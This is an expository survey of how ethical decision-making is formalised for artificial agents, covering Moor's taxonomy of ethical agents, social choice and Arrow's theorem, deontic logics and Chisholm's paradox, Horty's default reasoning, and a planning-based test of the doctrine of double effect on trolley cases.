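# Formalising Ethical Decision-Making in Artificial Agents: Logic, Preferences and Social Choice

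## What is an ethical decision problem for an artificial agent?

Researchers in machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence, try to build moral considerations into how programs and robots choose what to do. Some write duties and prohibitions as logical formulas, so that a program can derive what it may and may not do. Others represent what people care about as preferences or numerical rewards. Still others borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to turn many people's moral views into one course of action. All of these methods require someone to state the decision precisely enough for a computer to work on it. Even a rule that is clear enough to a person, such as "do not kill", must be turned into a test that a program can run on a list of options.

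### Agents, options and plans

Computer science uses the term "agent" broadly. In *Automating Moral Reasoning*, Slavkovik (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. She interprets both terms broadly, so a program's sensors can be its incoming data and its actuators can be its ability to change data that someone else will use. A chess program qualifies even though it never sees a board or lifts a piece, because the choice of move is what matters in chess. An agent here is therefore a program or robot that chooses among options based on information about its situation.

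A decision problem consists of a set of options and any information about them that bears on the choice, such as their consequences, costs and probabilities. An option is something the agent can do at the time of the choice. It may be a single action or a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions, such as fetching the medicine, taking it to the patient and calling the nurse.

According to Slavkovik, whether a decision problem is ethical depends on whose objectives, preferences and constraints count. A hungry person choosing a restaurant by price and distance is making an ordinary decision. If she much prefers meat to tofu but ranks the vegan dishes higher because of animal suffering, she is making a moral one. This account is rather thin, since a promise to someone who has since died does not obviously fit it, but it does show that an ethical agent also needs facts about how others fare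 and some standard for weighing them.

### Which agents the work concerns

The philosopher James Moor sorted ethical agents into four kinds in 2006 and restated the scheme with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007).

An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Moor's weightier example is the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride racing camels in Qatar. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, has no representation of honesty, but its programmers made it pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and resolve conflicts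 between principles. Moor had no real examples in 2007, so he cited Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor recommended explicit ethical agents as the target for research, because he thought that aiming for full ones was too ambitious and that stopping at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". An implicit agent such as a cash machine also has no ethical decision to compute, because its designers did the moral thinking before it was switched on. Research on explicit agents does not need to settle the metaphysics of full agency first, since, as Moor pointed out, a chess program plays good chess without consciousness or free will. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) still restricts its survey of the field to explicit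 agents, for much the same reasons.

The roboticist Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, describes unequal gaps between the four kinds of agent: a small step from impact to implicit agents, a much bigger one to explicit agents, and then a "huge gulf" to the fourth kind. The line between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp, and Moor allowed that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) tried to make it clearer in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. As Slavkovik later summarised the proposal, both kinds of agent can recognise when a moral decision is needed, but an implicit agent leaves the decision to a human operator or to constraints that a human has set, while an explicit agent makes it autonomously. By that test, Moor's cash machine would arguably not count even as an implicit agent.

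An explicit ethical agent is not necessarily a good one. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction, and Moor noted that a household robot following it literally might have to leave home and travel the world preventing injuries.

### Where the principles come from

Researchers usually take their principles from three traditions in moral philosophy, which matter here only as sources for formal systems.

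In consequentialism, the rightness of an action depends on its outcomes. According to utilitarianism, the best-known version, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A formal version needs a function that assigns values to outcomes and a procedure for finding the maximum. In deontology, morality is a system of rights and duties that makes some kinds of action obligatory and others forbidden, so it is natural to formalise it as a set of rules or constraints. Virtue ethics is centred on character, and the guiding question is what a just or courageous person would do. It is the hardest of the three to formalise because its defenders deny that a list of rules or a quantity to maximise could capture good character.

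In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) assessed how all three traditions could be implemented in machines. They judged that rules are easy to implement but may be rigid, calculations of consequences are complex and may be faulty, and virtue is opaque and takes extensive training. They also thought the traditions shared a problem. Nobody can specify "don't lie" in terms of machine movements, so the machine would have to understand which acts of communication amount to lying in the context, and they suspected that this takes something like general intelligence. Most formal work avoids this difficulty by having designers give the program a description that already states the morally loaded part, such as "this action kills one person", for the program to reason from.

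### From factors to a decision

Once the description is given, *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) splits the remaining work into three stages. The agent faces a finite set of options A in a context c, and F is the set of factors that might be relevant to the choice.

*Evaluation* identifies the factors morally relevant to each option in this context and determines how the option fares on them. *Assessment* uses the result to classify the options and returns the permissible subset of A, which contains the options that the ethical principle in use does not forbid. *Decision* selects from the permissible options and carries out the selection.

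Their running example is a content-moderation program that must either censor a post or leave it up. The post contains the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl", and the context is a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. The candidate factors include the hour of posting and the author's name, which evaluation discards as morally irrelevant. Three factors survive, and Baum and Slavkovik mark each option as favourable, unfavourable or neutral on them:

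| Factor | Censor | Leave up |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a naked child | + | − |
| Photo in the public domain | neutral | + |
| Historically relevant document | − | + |

An agent could finish the evaluation by counting the favourable marks, which gives censoring 1 and leaving the post up 2. It could instead let the most decisive factor settle each option's score. If history is decisive against censoring and the child's nakedness is decisive against leaving the post up, both options get a negative score and tie.

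Assessment now needs a rule for turning marks into permissions. If an option must have at least two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single unfavourable mark excludes an option, neither option is permissible. If one favourable mark is enough, both are permissible, and the agent must choose between them at the decision stage. It can take the option with the higher score, or consider factors such as efficiency or the users' morally insignificant preferences, so long as these do not override the ethical constraints. When no option is permissible, the agent needs a fallback. Baum and Slavkovik mention choosing the least objectionable option, asking a human, or deferring action, and they count handling such cases as part of the agent's moral competence.

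Even in this small example, the verdict can depend on a single entry in the list of relevant factors. When they introduce the case, Baum and Slavkovik list among the salient considerations that the girl in the picture, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is alive, but their formal version omits this from the relevant factors without argument. Their formal list of factors relevant to censoring contains only the child's nakedness, yet their table of marks also counts the loss of a historical document against it. The veto rule forbids both options if we use the table, but permits only censorship if we use the list, because censoring then has no unfavourable mark.

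A choice function takes a set of options and returns a subset of them. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which a moral theory's practical content is a "rightness" function, a choice function that returns the permissible options. Two theories can share a rightness function and disagree about why the permitted actions are right. The paper leaves open whether a machine needs to get the reasons right too, or only the actions.

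### Many people, one choice

Someone had to fill in that table of marks, and another person might fill it in differently. Moral aggregation combines several moral considerations into one assessment of an option, while social aggregation combines several people's preferences or judgments into one. Social choice theorists have studied social aggregation since long before computers existed. Baum and Slavkovik argue that it cannot replace moral aggregation.

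A preference profile is a list of rankings of the options, one for each voter. A voting rule maps each profile to one or more winning options. Under the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the highest total wins.

Suppose the moderation program can also put the photograph behind a warning screen, and three people rank the three options from best to worst. The two profiles below are examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with moderation options in place of letters.

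| Voter | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | remove, warn, leave | warn, remove, leave |
| 2 | warn, leave, remove | leave, remove, warn |
| 3 | leave, remove, warn | warn, leave, remove |

In the first profile, majority voting on pairs of options produces a cycle. Voters 1 and 3 prefer removing to warning, voters 1 and 2 prefer warning to leaving, and voters 2 and 3 prefer leaving to removing. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but whichever option the program picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

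The Borda count never produces a cycle, since it ranks options by their total scores. In the first profile every option scores 3. In the second, warning scores 4, leaving 3 and removing 2. In both profiles, voter 1 prefers removing to leaving, and voters 2 and 3 prefer leaving to removing. Yet the Borda count ties these two options in the first profile and puts leaving ahead in the second, only because voters changed where they ranked warning.

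Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any method could avoid both kinds of trouble. His subject was the social welfare function, which takes a profile and returns a collective comparison of all the options rather than just a winner. He considered five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the function accepts every possible profile of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
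- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the output ranks x strictly above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the output always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every voter compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the output compares x and y the same way in both.

Arrow's theorem is that, with a finite number of voters and more than two options, no social welfare function satisfies all five.

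Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues give a short proof in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*. A group of voters is decisive if the output must rank x above y whenever everyone in the group does. By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive. Independence and weak Pareto together imply that a group able to settle one pair of options can settle every pair. If a decisive group of two or more voters is divided in two, a profile with the same shape as the majority cycle above shows that one of the parts must be decisive on its own. Repeatedly dividing the decisive part eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

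Arrow's theorem does not prevent a group from voting. The Borda count, for example, gives a winner or a tie for every profile, though it violates independence. A designer who knows in advance that certain preferences will not occur can drop unrestricted domain. The theorem also assumes that the only inputs are rankings, which do not record how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments", and whoever designs a voting rule for a machine has to make a value judgment about which of them to give up.

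### How the two fields met

Machine ethics and computational social choice are about the same age but developed mostly separately. In 2005, AAAI, the learned society for AI research, held an autumn symposium that included a paper on implementing two ethical theories and another on a utilitarian robot (AAAI, 2005). Slavkovik dates machine ethics from 2006, the year of Moor's classification. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argued that the field was urgent, noting that South Korea had brought together more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010.

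Computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, formed in the early 2000s. Part of its appeal was that groups of software agents also need to make joint decisions. Brandt and colleagues remark that a designer can switch freely between voting rules in such low-stakes settings, which nobody can do with a national constitution. This kind of experimentation is harder to justify when the decisions are ethical.

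Philosophers, computer scientists and roboticists met in May 2016 for a seminar on "Engineering Moral Agents" at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In their report on the seminar, Fisher and colleagues divided the task into formalising ethics and implementing the result, and conceded that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality existed. The participants discussed logic, decision theory and List's choice functions as candidate formats.

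Greene and colleagues had made the connection to voting explicit earlier that year. Their paper was a proposal rather than a working system, and it won a prize in a competition for "Blue Sky" ideas, according to Wright (2016) in *Great Innovative Idea*. They observed that if a group of humans and machines simply aggregates its preferences, the winning option may violate any given ethical principle. So they wanted to replace this aggregation with a "fusion" of preferences, moral values, ethical principles and safety constraints. Some principles would be hard constraints, which an option either satisfies or violates. Others would be soft constraints, which an option could satisfy to some degree and which could be overridden if a bad action led to enough good overall. Where outcomes were uncertain, the system would keep the probability of violating an ethical law below a fixed bound.

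They also warned that voting theory would need to be adapted for groups of agents. An election typically has many voters and a few candidates, whereas a group of agents may be small and face an enormous number of options, each a combination of interacting features. Preferences may be missing or imprecise, and computing the winner may take too long. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) identifies the follow-up as a voting system that other researchers built on people's answers to driverless-car dilemmas.

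Greene and colleagues asked, but did not settle, whether a system could represent its ethical principles as the preferences of an additional, imaginary agent. The system could then use existing voting methods unchanged. But under most voting rules the other agents could outvote this one, and they presumably should not be able to override a principle against killing people.

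## How can duties be written in logic?

If nobody may outvote a rule against killing, the rule works more like a premise for a program to reason from than like a preference. Deontic logic, the study of this kind of reasoning, adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic, so that a program given a list of duties and facts can derive what it may and may not do. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned deontic logic into a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951.

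### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, has one basic operator. Op means "it is obligatory that p", where p is any sentence. The other notions come from this one with the help of negation, written ¬. An action is forbidden if O¬p holds, where p describes the action, and permissible if O¬p does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists three principles that the system adds to ordinary propositional logic:

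- *K*: if O(p → q) and Op, then Oq.
- *D*: if Op, then not O¬p.
- *Necessitation*: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is Op.

The arrow is the material conditional of elementary logic. The sentence p → q is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. So it is true whenever p is false, which causes a problem discussed below.

Logicians interpret the system using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable (or, loosely, ideal), meaning that everything obligatory in the given world is true in them. Op holds if p is true in all the acceptable worlds, and p is permissible if it is true in at least one. Our own world may not be among them, so obligations can go unfulfilled. The one requirement is that there is always at least one acceptable world, so D holds, because if p were both obligatory and forbidden,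 it would be both true and false in that world.

The principles also imply that obligations are inherited, meaning that if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. Necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. In 1941 Alf Ross noticed an awkward consequence. Mailing a letter logically implies mailing it or burning it, so someone who ought to mail a letter also ought to mail it or burn it, and can fulfil this second obligation by burning it. Some logicians reply that the inference is harmless and only sounds odd when said aloud. It is harmless for a program that has to satisfy all of its obligations, because burning the letter still violates the obligation to mail it. But a program that works through a list of derived obligations one at a time might burn the letter.

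### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm found a more serious problem in 1963. He considered four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Logicians call the third sentence a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone violates another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that such obligations are common in morality and law, such as duties to apologise, pay a fine or compensate someone. An artificial agent would need them too, since it will sometimes fail to do what it should. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features.

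Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. From O(g → t) and Og, principle K gives Ot. Jones ought to tell them.
2. From ¬g → O¬t and ¬g, ordinary logic gives O¬t. Jones ought not to tell them.
3. By D, Ot implies that O¬t is false.

Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a program with these four premises could derive any obligation whatsoever.

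The literal translation puts the O outside the conditional in the second sentence and inside it in the third. Treating the two alike removes the contradiction, but makes one of the sentences follow from another. Suppose we write the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t). It then follows from the first, because ¬g → ¬t is true whenever g is true, so by inheritance Og implies O(¬g → ¬t). Og also implies O(¬g → t), so the new formula gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home. Suppose instead we write the second sentence as g → Ot. It then follows from the fourth, because a material conditional with a false first part is true.

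Giving up D does not help much either. Ot and O¬t would no longer contradict each other, but together they would imply that a contradiction is obligatory and, by inheritance, that everything is obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further "pragmatic oddity" in a version of the puzzle about promises. Suppose someone ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise if they break it. If they break it, they then have an obligation to keep the promise *and* apologise for not keeping it.

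### Conditional obligation as a ranking of worlds

One repair is to use dyadic deontic logic, which expresses conditional obligations with a two-place operator instead of combining O with the arrow. O(q|p) means "if p, then it ought to be that q". Bengt Hansson's 1969 version ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation Oq is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

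We can check Chisholm's sentences against a ranking of the four things that Jones might do:

| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | goes and tells |
| 2 | stays and does not tell |
| 3 | goes and does not tell |
| 4 | stays but tells |

In the best world, he goes, so Og is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells, so O(t|g) is true. In the best world where he stays, he does not tell, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. All three sentences are compatible with his staying at home. They are also independent. For example, swapping ranks 2 and 4 makes only the third false.

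According to this ranking, Jones should tell his neighbours he is coming, even though he is not going. Ot is true because telling them is part of the best world. We cannot derive O¬t from O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g, because the logic lacks the principle of *factual detachment*, which turns a conditional obligation into an unconditional one whenever its condition is true.

In 1984, James Forrester gave a good reason to be wary of factual detachment. Suppose that Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her at all, and that he will in fact kill her. Factual detachment then gives him an obligation to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. Many logicians who favour dyadic operators therefore allow detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. On this view, once it is too late for Jones to go to his neighbours, he ought not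 to tell them he is coming. A program that uses this restricted principle needs to represent what it can still change as well as what is true.

### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre made a more radical change in 2000. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that given a, it ought to be that x. The logic takes facts as input and returns the obligations in force. A norm written this way is neither true nor false, which suits philosophers who doubt that norms can be either.

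*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) works through Chisholm's case. With the letters used above, the norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds, and the input is the fact ¬g. The simplest output operation applies every norm whose condition follows from the facts. It gives g and ¬t, so Jones ought to go and ought not to tell. These obligations are consistent, but going without telling violates the second norm. Other operations feed obligations back in as further inputs, so that an obligation from one norm can trigger another. Here the inputs then include both g and ¬g, and the output is inconsistent.

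In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints, which require the output to be consistent with a chosen set of sentences, here the fact that Jones does not go. The program drops as few norms as it can to achieve this, in this case only (⊤, g). The remaining norms give ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell them. Steen notes that the obligation to help is still in force in principle, although the output omits it.

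Facts serve as constraints for much the same reason that detachment is restricted. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), which embeds a ranking-based logic of conditional obligation in constrained input/output logic, traces the idea to Hansson's view that the input is settled. What has happened cannot be undone, and an obligation should be something one can still fulfil.

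The basic dyadic logic implies that Jones has a duty to tell, while constrained input/output logic implies that he has a duty not to. I would not call either a mistake, because the first concerns what would be best overall and the second concerns what to do now that he is staying. An agent in the middle of a task usually needs the second kind of answer, but if its designer treats a future wrong as a settled fact, the agent is back in Doe's position.

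Steen also built a prototype, rio, that does these calculations by turning them into problems for SAT solvers, which are programs that test whether a propositional formula can be true. Rio computes a finite description of all the obligations that apply. Previous work had concentrated on checking whether one particular thing is obligatory, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation would have to guess which obligations to check and could miss an important one. Steen tried rio on illustrative examples, which give little evidence of how well it would handle a large body of rules. Constrained reasoning is also computationally hard in the worst case.

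Treating obligations as outputs makes it unclear how to express a sentence in which an obligation is only one part, such as "she believes that murder is wrong" or "it is permissible that this be obligatory".

### When duties conflict

Jones has only one primary duty, but someone who promises one friend to meet him now and promises another not to has two that conflict. Axiom D rules out such conflicts in standard deontic logic. Constrained input/output logic can at least represent them. It drops just enough norms to restore consistency, which here means dropping one promise or the other. A "skeptical" program keeps only the obligations that survive whichever promise is dropped, so neither promise binds. A "credulous" program keeps those that survive in at least one case, so both promises bind even though the agent cannot keep both.

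Most conflicts are less evenly balanced. If I have agreed to meet you for lunch and my child starts choking, I should take the child to hospital. In the 1930s, W. D. Ross popularised the distinction between a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it, and what a person ought to do all things considered, which depends on which duties prevail.

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty expressed this kind of reasoning in default logic, which studies rules that hold unless something defeats them. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply his framework to an agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People wander about and may fall into the water. The agent has two default rules:

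- *Wait*: if a person is on the bridge, wait for them to cross.
- *Rescue*: if a person is drowning, pull them out.

Sometimes a person on the bridge blocks the agent's way to someone who is drowning, and the agent can reach the drowning person only by pushing the other into the water. Both rules then apply, but the agent cannot follow both.

Horty considers each set of rules the agent might act on, which he calls a scenario. A rule is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario. It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion. It is *defeated* if, given the facts, its conclusion is incompatible with that of a triggered rule with higher priority. A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding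 in it, which makes it a stable choice for an ideal reasoner.

Suppose that Rescue has priority over Wait. The scenario containing only Rescue is proper, because Rescue is triggered and nothing conflicts with it or defeats it, while Wait is both conflicted and defeated. The scenario containing only Wait is not proper, because Rescue defeats Wait. The agent therefore ought to rescue the drowning person. If the facts and reasons stay the same but Wait has priority, the same argument with the two rules swapped shows that the agent ought to wait.

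If neither rule has priority, both of these scenarios are proper. Horty allows two ways to derive the obligations. The first counts whatever follows from at least one proper scenario, which gives the agent two duties that it cannot both fulfil. The second counts only what follows from all of them, which gives the agent a duty to do one or the other. The agent that Baum and colleagues designed picks a proper scenario at random. They want it to learn its rules and priorities from a "moral judge", probably a human, who tells it what it should have done and why. They left evaluating the method to future work.

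A fixed order of priority is rather crude. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also describes Horty's variable-priority theories, in which reasons themselves determine the order. For example, a designer could add a rule that Wait takes priority when a lifeguard is already in the water. Horty's paper also covers considerations that cancel a reason without outweighing it, as when I learn that someone obtained my promise by fraud.

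Even so, an ordering of rules can't represent how strongly a duty applies. If Rescue has priority over Wait, it does so whether the swimmer is drowning or merely tired, unless someone writes separate rules for the two cases. Anderson and Anderson built medical systems that treat prima facie duties as matters of degree. When a patient refuses treatment, one of these systems, MedEthEx, advises the health worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2, for a serious violation, to +2, for the fullest satisfaction, on each of three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The Andersons gave a learning program cases on which medical ethicists agreed, and the program searched for a rule, based on differences between the scores, that would reproduce the ethicists' verdicts.

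Under the rule it found, the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good. The health worker should therefore accept a patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic if it comes from long-held religious beliefs, but try again if it comes from an irrational fear of medicine.

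In Horty's framework, a designer can state a priority explicitly, so anyone who disagrees can see exactly what to object to. The Andersons' method suits experts who find it easier to judge cases than to state principles. But it requires agreement on the training cases, and someone still has to decide whether a refusal scores +1 or +2 for autonomy.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

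Von Wright's 1951 deontic operators applied to acts. Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, recounts how the field then moved from what someone ought to do to what ought to be the case, partly influenced by developments in modal logic in the 1960s. As a result, standard deontic logic can express that a candle ought to be lit, but has no special way to express that lighting it is Jane's job.

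"Seeing to it that" logic, or STIT, adds an operator for agency. Let [Jane]p mean that Jane sees to it that p, and let p be "the candle is lit". Then O¬[Jane]p means that Jane ought not to light the candle, and she can comply by doing nothing. By contrast, O[Jane]¬p means that she ought to see to it that the candle is not lit, so she may have to lock it in a box to stop others from lighting it. The same distinction separates a robot's duty not to injure people from a duty to prevent their injuries, and Asimov's First Law imposes both.

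These formulas still place an ordinary "it ought to be that" in front of a statement about what Jane does. In 2001 Horty argued that this differs from saying what Jane ought to do. Suppose an agent can gamble $5. If he gambles, he ends up with either $10 or nothing, and if he does not, he keeps his $5. The best possible world is one in which he gambles and wins, so according to the ideal-worlds reading, it ought to be that he gambles. But without knowing the odds, it seems wrong to say that he ought to gamble.

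Horty's alternative compares choices instead of worlds. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good however the rest of the world turns out, and better in some cases. An agent ought to see to it that p only if every undominated choice guarantees p. Gambling is better than not gambling if the gambler would win and worse if he would lose, so neither choice dominates the other and he has no obligation either way. Critics have replied that similar problems arise when nobody is acting. If they are right, the problems may come from the focus on the best worlds and not from the neglect of agency.

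Researchers have tried to use this logic in robots. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a proposal to make robots behave in ethically correct ways by encoding an axiomatisation of Horty's multi-agent logic in Athena, a system for constructing and checking proofs.

### Trying out the logics on a computer

Designers now have several logics to choose from but little guidance about which one suits a given set of norms. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for experimenting with these logics.

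Writing a theorem prover for each new deontic logic would be tedious, so LogiKEy defines these logics inside higher-order logic, which is more expressive and already has good provers. Higher-order logic allows general statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. LogiKEy treats a sentence as a property that worlds can have or lack. In standard deontic logic, Op becomes the property that a world w has if p is true of every world that is acceptable from w. In symbols, (Op)(w) means ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v)), where R(w, v) means that v is acceptable from w. Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III can then search for proofs, and model finders such as Nitpick can search for a situation in which a given set of sentences is true. A designer could use a prover to look for the contradiction in the literal version of Chisholm's sentences, and a model finder to look for a ranking like the one in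 the table above that satisfies the dyadic version.

LogiKEy has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal theories that designers write in them, and particular applications. If an application gives an absurd result, the designer can revise the theory or the logic underneath it. Benzmüller and colleagues report two case studies. One concerns the European Union's data protection regulation, which includes contrary-to-duty obligations such as the duty to erase unlawfully processed personal data. The other formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's "Principle of Generic Consistency", which required an extended deontic logic.

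Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program is guaranteed to answer every question we put to it. Benzmüller and colleagues say that this was often not a problem in their case studies. That is encouraging for testing a theory, but less so for controlling a robot that has to act within a second. They intend to put such a reasoner into autonomous systems eventually, where it would check actions proposed by a separate planner before the system carries them out. One of their examples is a smart home that has to reconcile the norms of different stakeholders.

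### Does the choice of logic settle moral questions?

Choosing a deontic logic commits a designer to ethical claims before any norms are added. In standard deontic logic, axiom D rules out irreconcilable obligations, and necessitation implies that something is always obligatory, even in a universe with nobody in it. Whether Jones should tell his neighbours that he is coming also depended on which repair we chose.

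People who use these logics have several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, necessitation is largely a technical convenience that few people have defended on its merits. Some defend D by saying that standard deontic logic is about what one ought to do all things considered, and that only prima facie duties conflict. This defence works well for the choking child but less well for the two incompatible promises, where it requires assuming that one promise prevails or that neither binds, which believers in moral dilemmas deny.

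Another response is to adopt a weaker logic that assumes fewer disputed principles, but then fewer conclusions follow from it. Suppose I have promised both to meet Jones and not to meet him. I also ought to visit Tom, and I ought to give Tom a letter if I visit him. The letter has nothing to do with Jones. Yet each of the three main ways of weakening standard deontic logic to tolerate the conflict also blocks the conclusion that I ought to give Tom the letter. Newer "adaptive" logics try to avoid this by suspending the usual principles only for the obligations that conflict.

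Baum and colleagues require only that the agent's action be justifiable by the reasons it has, and they set aside which action is right when the bridge is blocked. This is a sensible way to make progress on the engineering, although the order of priority still determines who ends up in the water.

I think Benzmüller and colleagues have the best reply, which is to test the logic as well as the norms. A designer can run the same norms under several logics and see where the verdicts differ. The choice of logic is still a moral one, but this makes it visible and easier to reverse. Somebody still has to judge which verdicts are acceptable, and sometimes how to describe the case. The standard approach in input/output logic treats Jones's staying at home as a violation and gives priority to the contrary-to-duty norm. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) points out that one could also see such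 a case as an exception, in which case the primary obligation should have priority. A theorem prover cannot determine which description is right from the mere fact that Jones stayed at home.

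## How can a plan be tested for harm, benefit and intention?

A rule against killing, written in deontic logic, gives the same verdict however the death comes about. People often make finer distinctions. Many would let a doctor give a dying patient enough morphine to stop her pain, even if the doctor knows it may shorten her life, but would not let the doctor give her the same dose in order to kill her. To draw this distinction, a program needs a model of what each action causes, how it causes it, and what the agent is trying to achieve.

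### What the model has to contain

Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, already use models with most of the necessary parts. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, build on one with four components:

- *State variables*, each with a list of possible values. A variable together with one of its values, such as "the lever points left", is a fact. A state gives every variable a value.
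- *Actions*, each with preconditions and effects. An effect can depend on the state, as when a tram goes left only if the lever points left.
- *Exogenous actions*, which happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as the tram moving forward.
- An *initial state* and a *goal*, which is a set of facts that the agent wants to be true at the end.

For ethical judgments, Lindner and colleagues add a utility function, which ordinary planning does not need. It assigns a number to every fact and to every action available to the agent, negative for bad and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum of the numbers for its facts. Actions have their own numbers because a deontologist may think that lying is wrong whatever its consequences.

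The causal links are implicit in the preconditions and effects. To find out whether B depended on A, the program removes A, reruns the plan and checks whether B still happens.

The main examples are two versions of the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the tram's path. In the model, the five are together worth +5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man +1 alive and −1 dead. Pulling the lever and pushing the man each lead to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing leads to −4 in both cases. A program that only adds up these values would therefore rate the two actions equally.

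### The doctrine of double effect

People generally do not treat them alike. According to surveys cited by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, respondents tend to accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man. The doctrine of double effect is one attempt to explain why. It has its roots in Catholic theology, as Dennis (2024) notes in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, and it concerns actions that have both good and bad effects. In the version that Lindner and colleagues use, a plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

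- *Act*: no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- *Good aim*: at least one of the agent's goals is good.
- *No bad aim*: none of the agent's goals is bad.
- *Means*: no bad fact is a means to a goal.
- *Proportion*: the final state has a positive total value.

To apply the means condition, the program deletes the bad effect from the plan and runs the plan again. If the agent no longer reaches the goal, the harm was a means to it; otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

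Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. The act is neutral, the only goal is that the five people survive, and the final state is worth 4. If we delete the one man's death, the tram still goes down the side track and the five still survive, so his death is a side effect.

Pushing the man has the same goal and the same total, so it meets both conditions on aims and the proportion condition. It fails the means condition. If we delete the effect that leaves the man dead on the track, he is still on the bridge when the tram moves forward, and the tram kills the five. The push also fails the act condition, but only because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a utility of −1. Berreby and colleagues treat pushing as neutral. They agree that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but think that pushing, unlike lying or stealing, is not wrong in itself. If pushing is neutral, the verdict against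 the push depends on the means condition.

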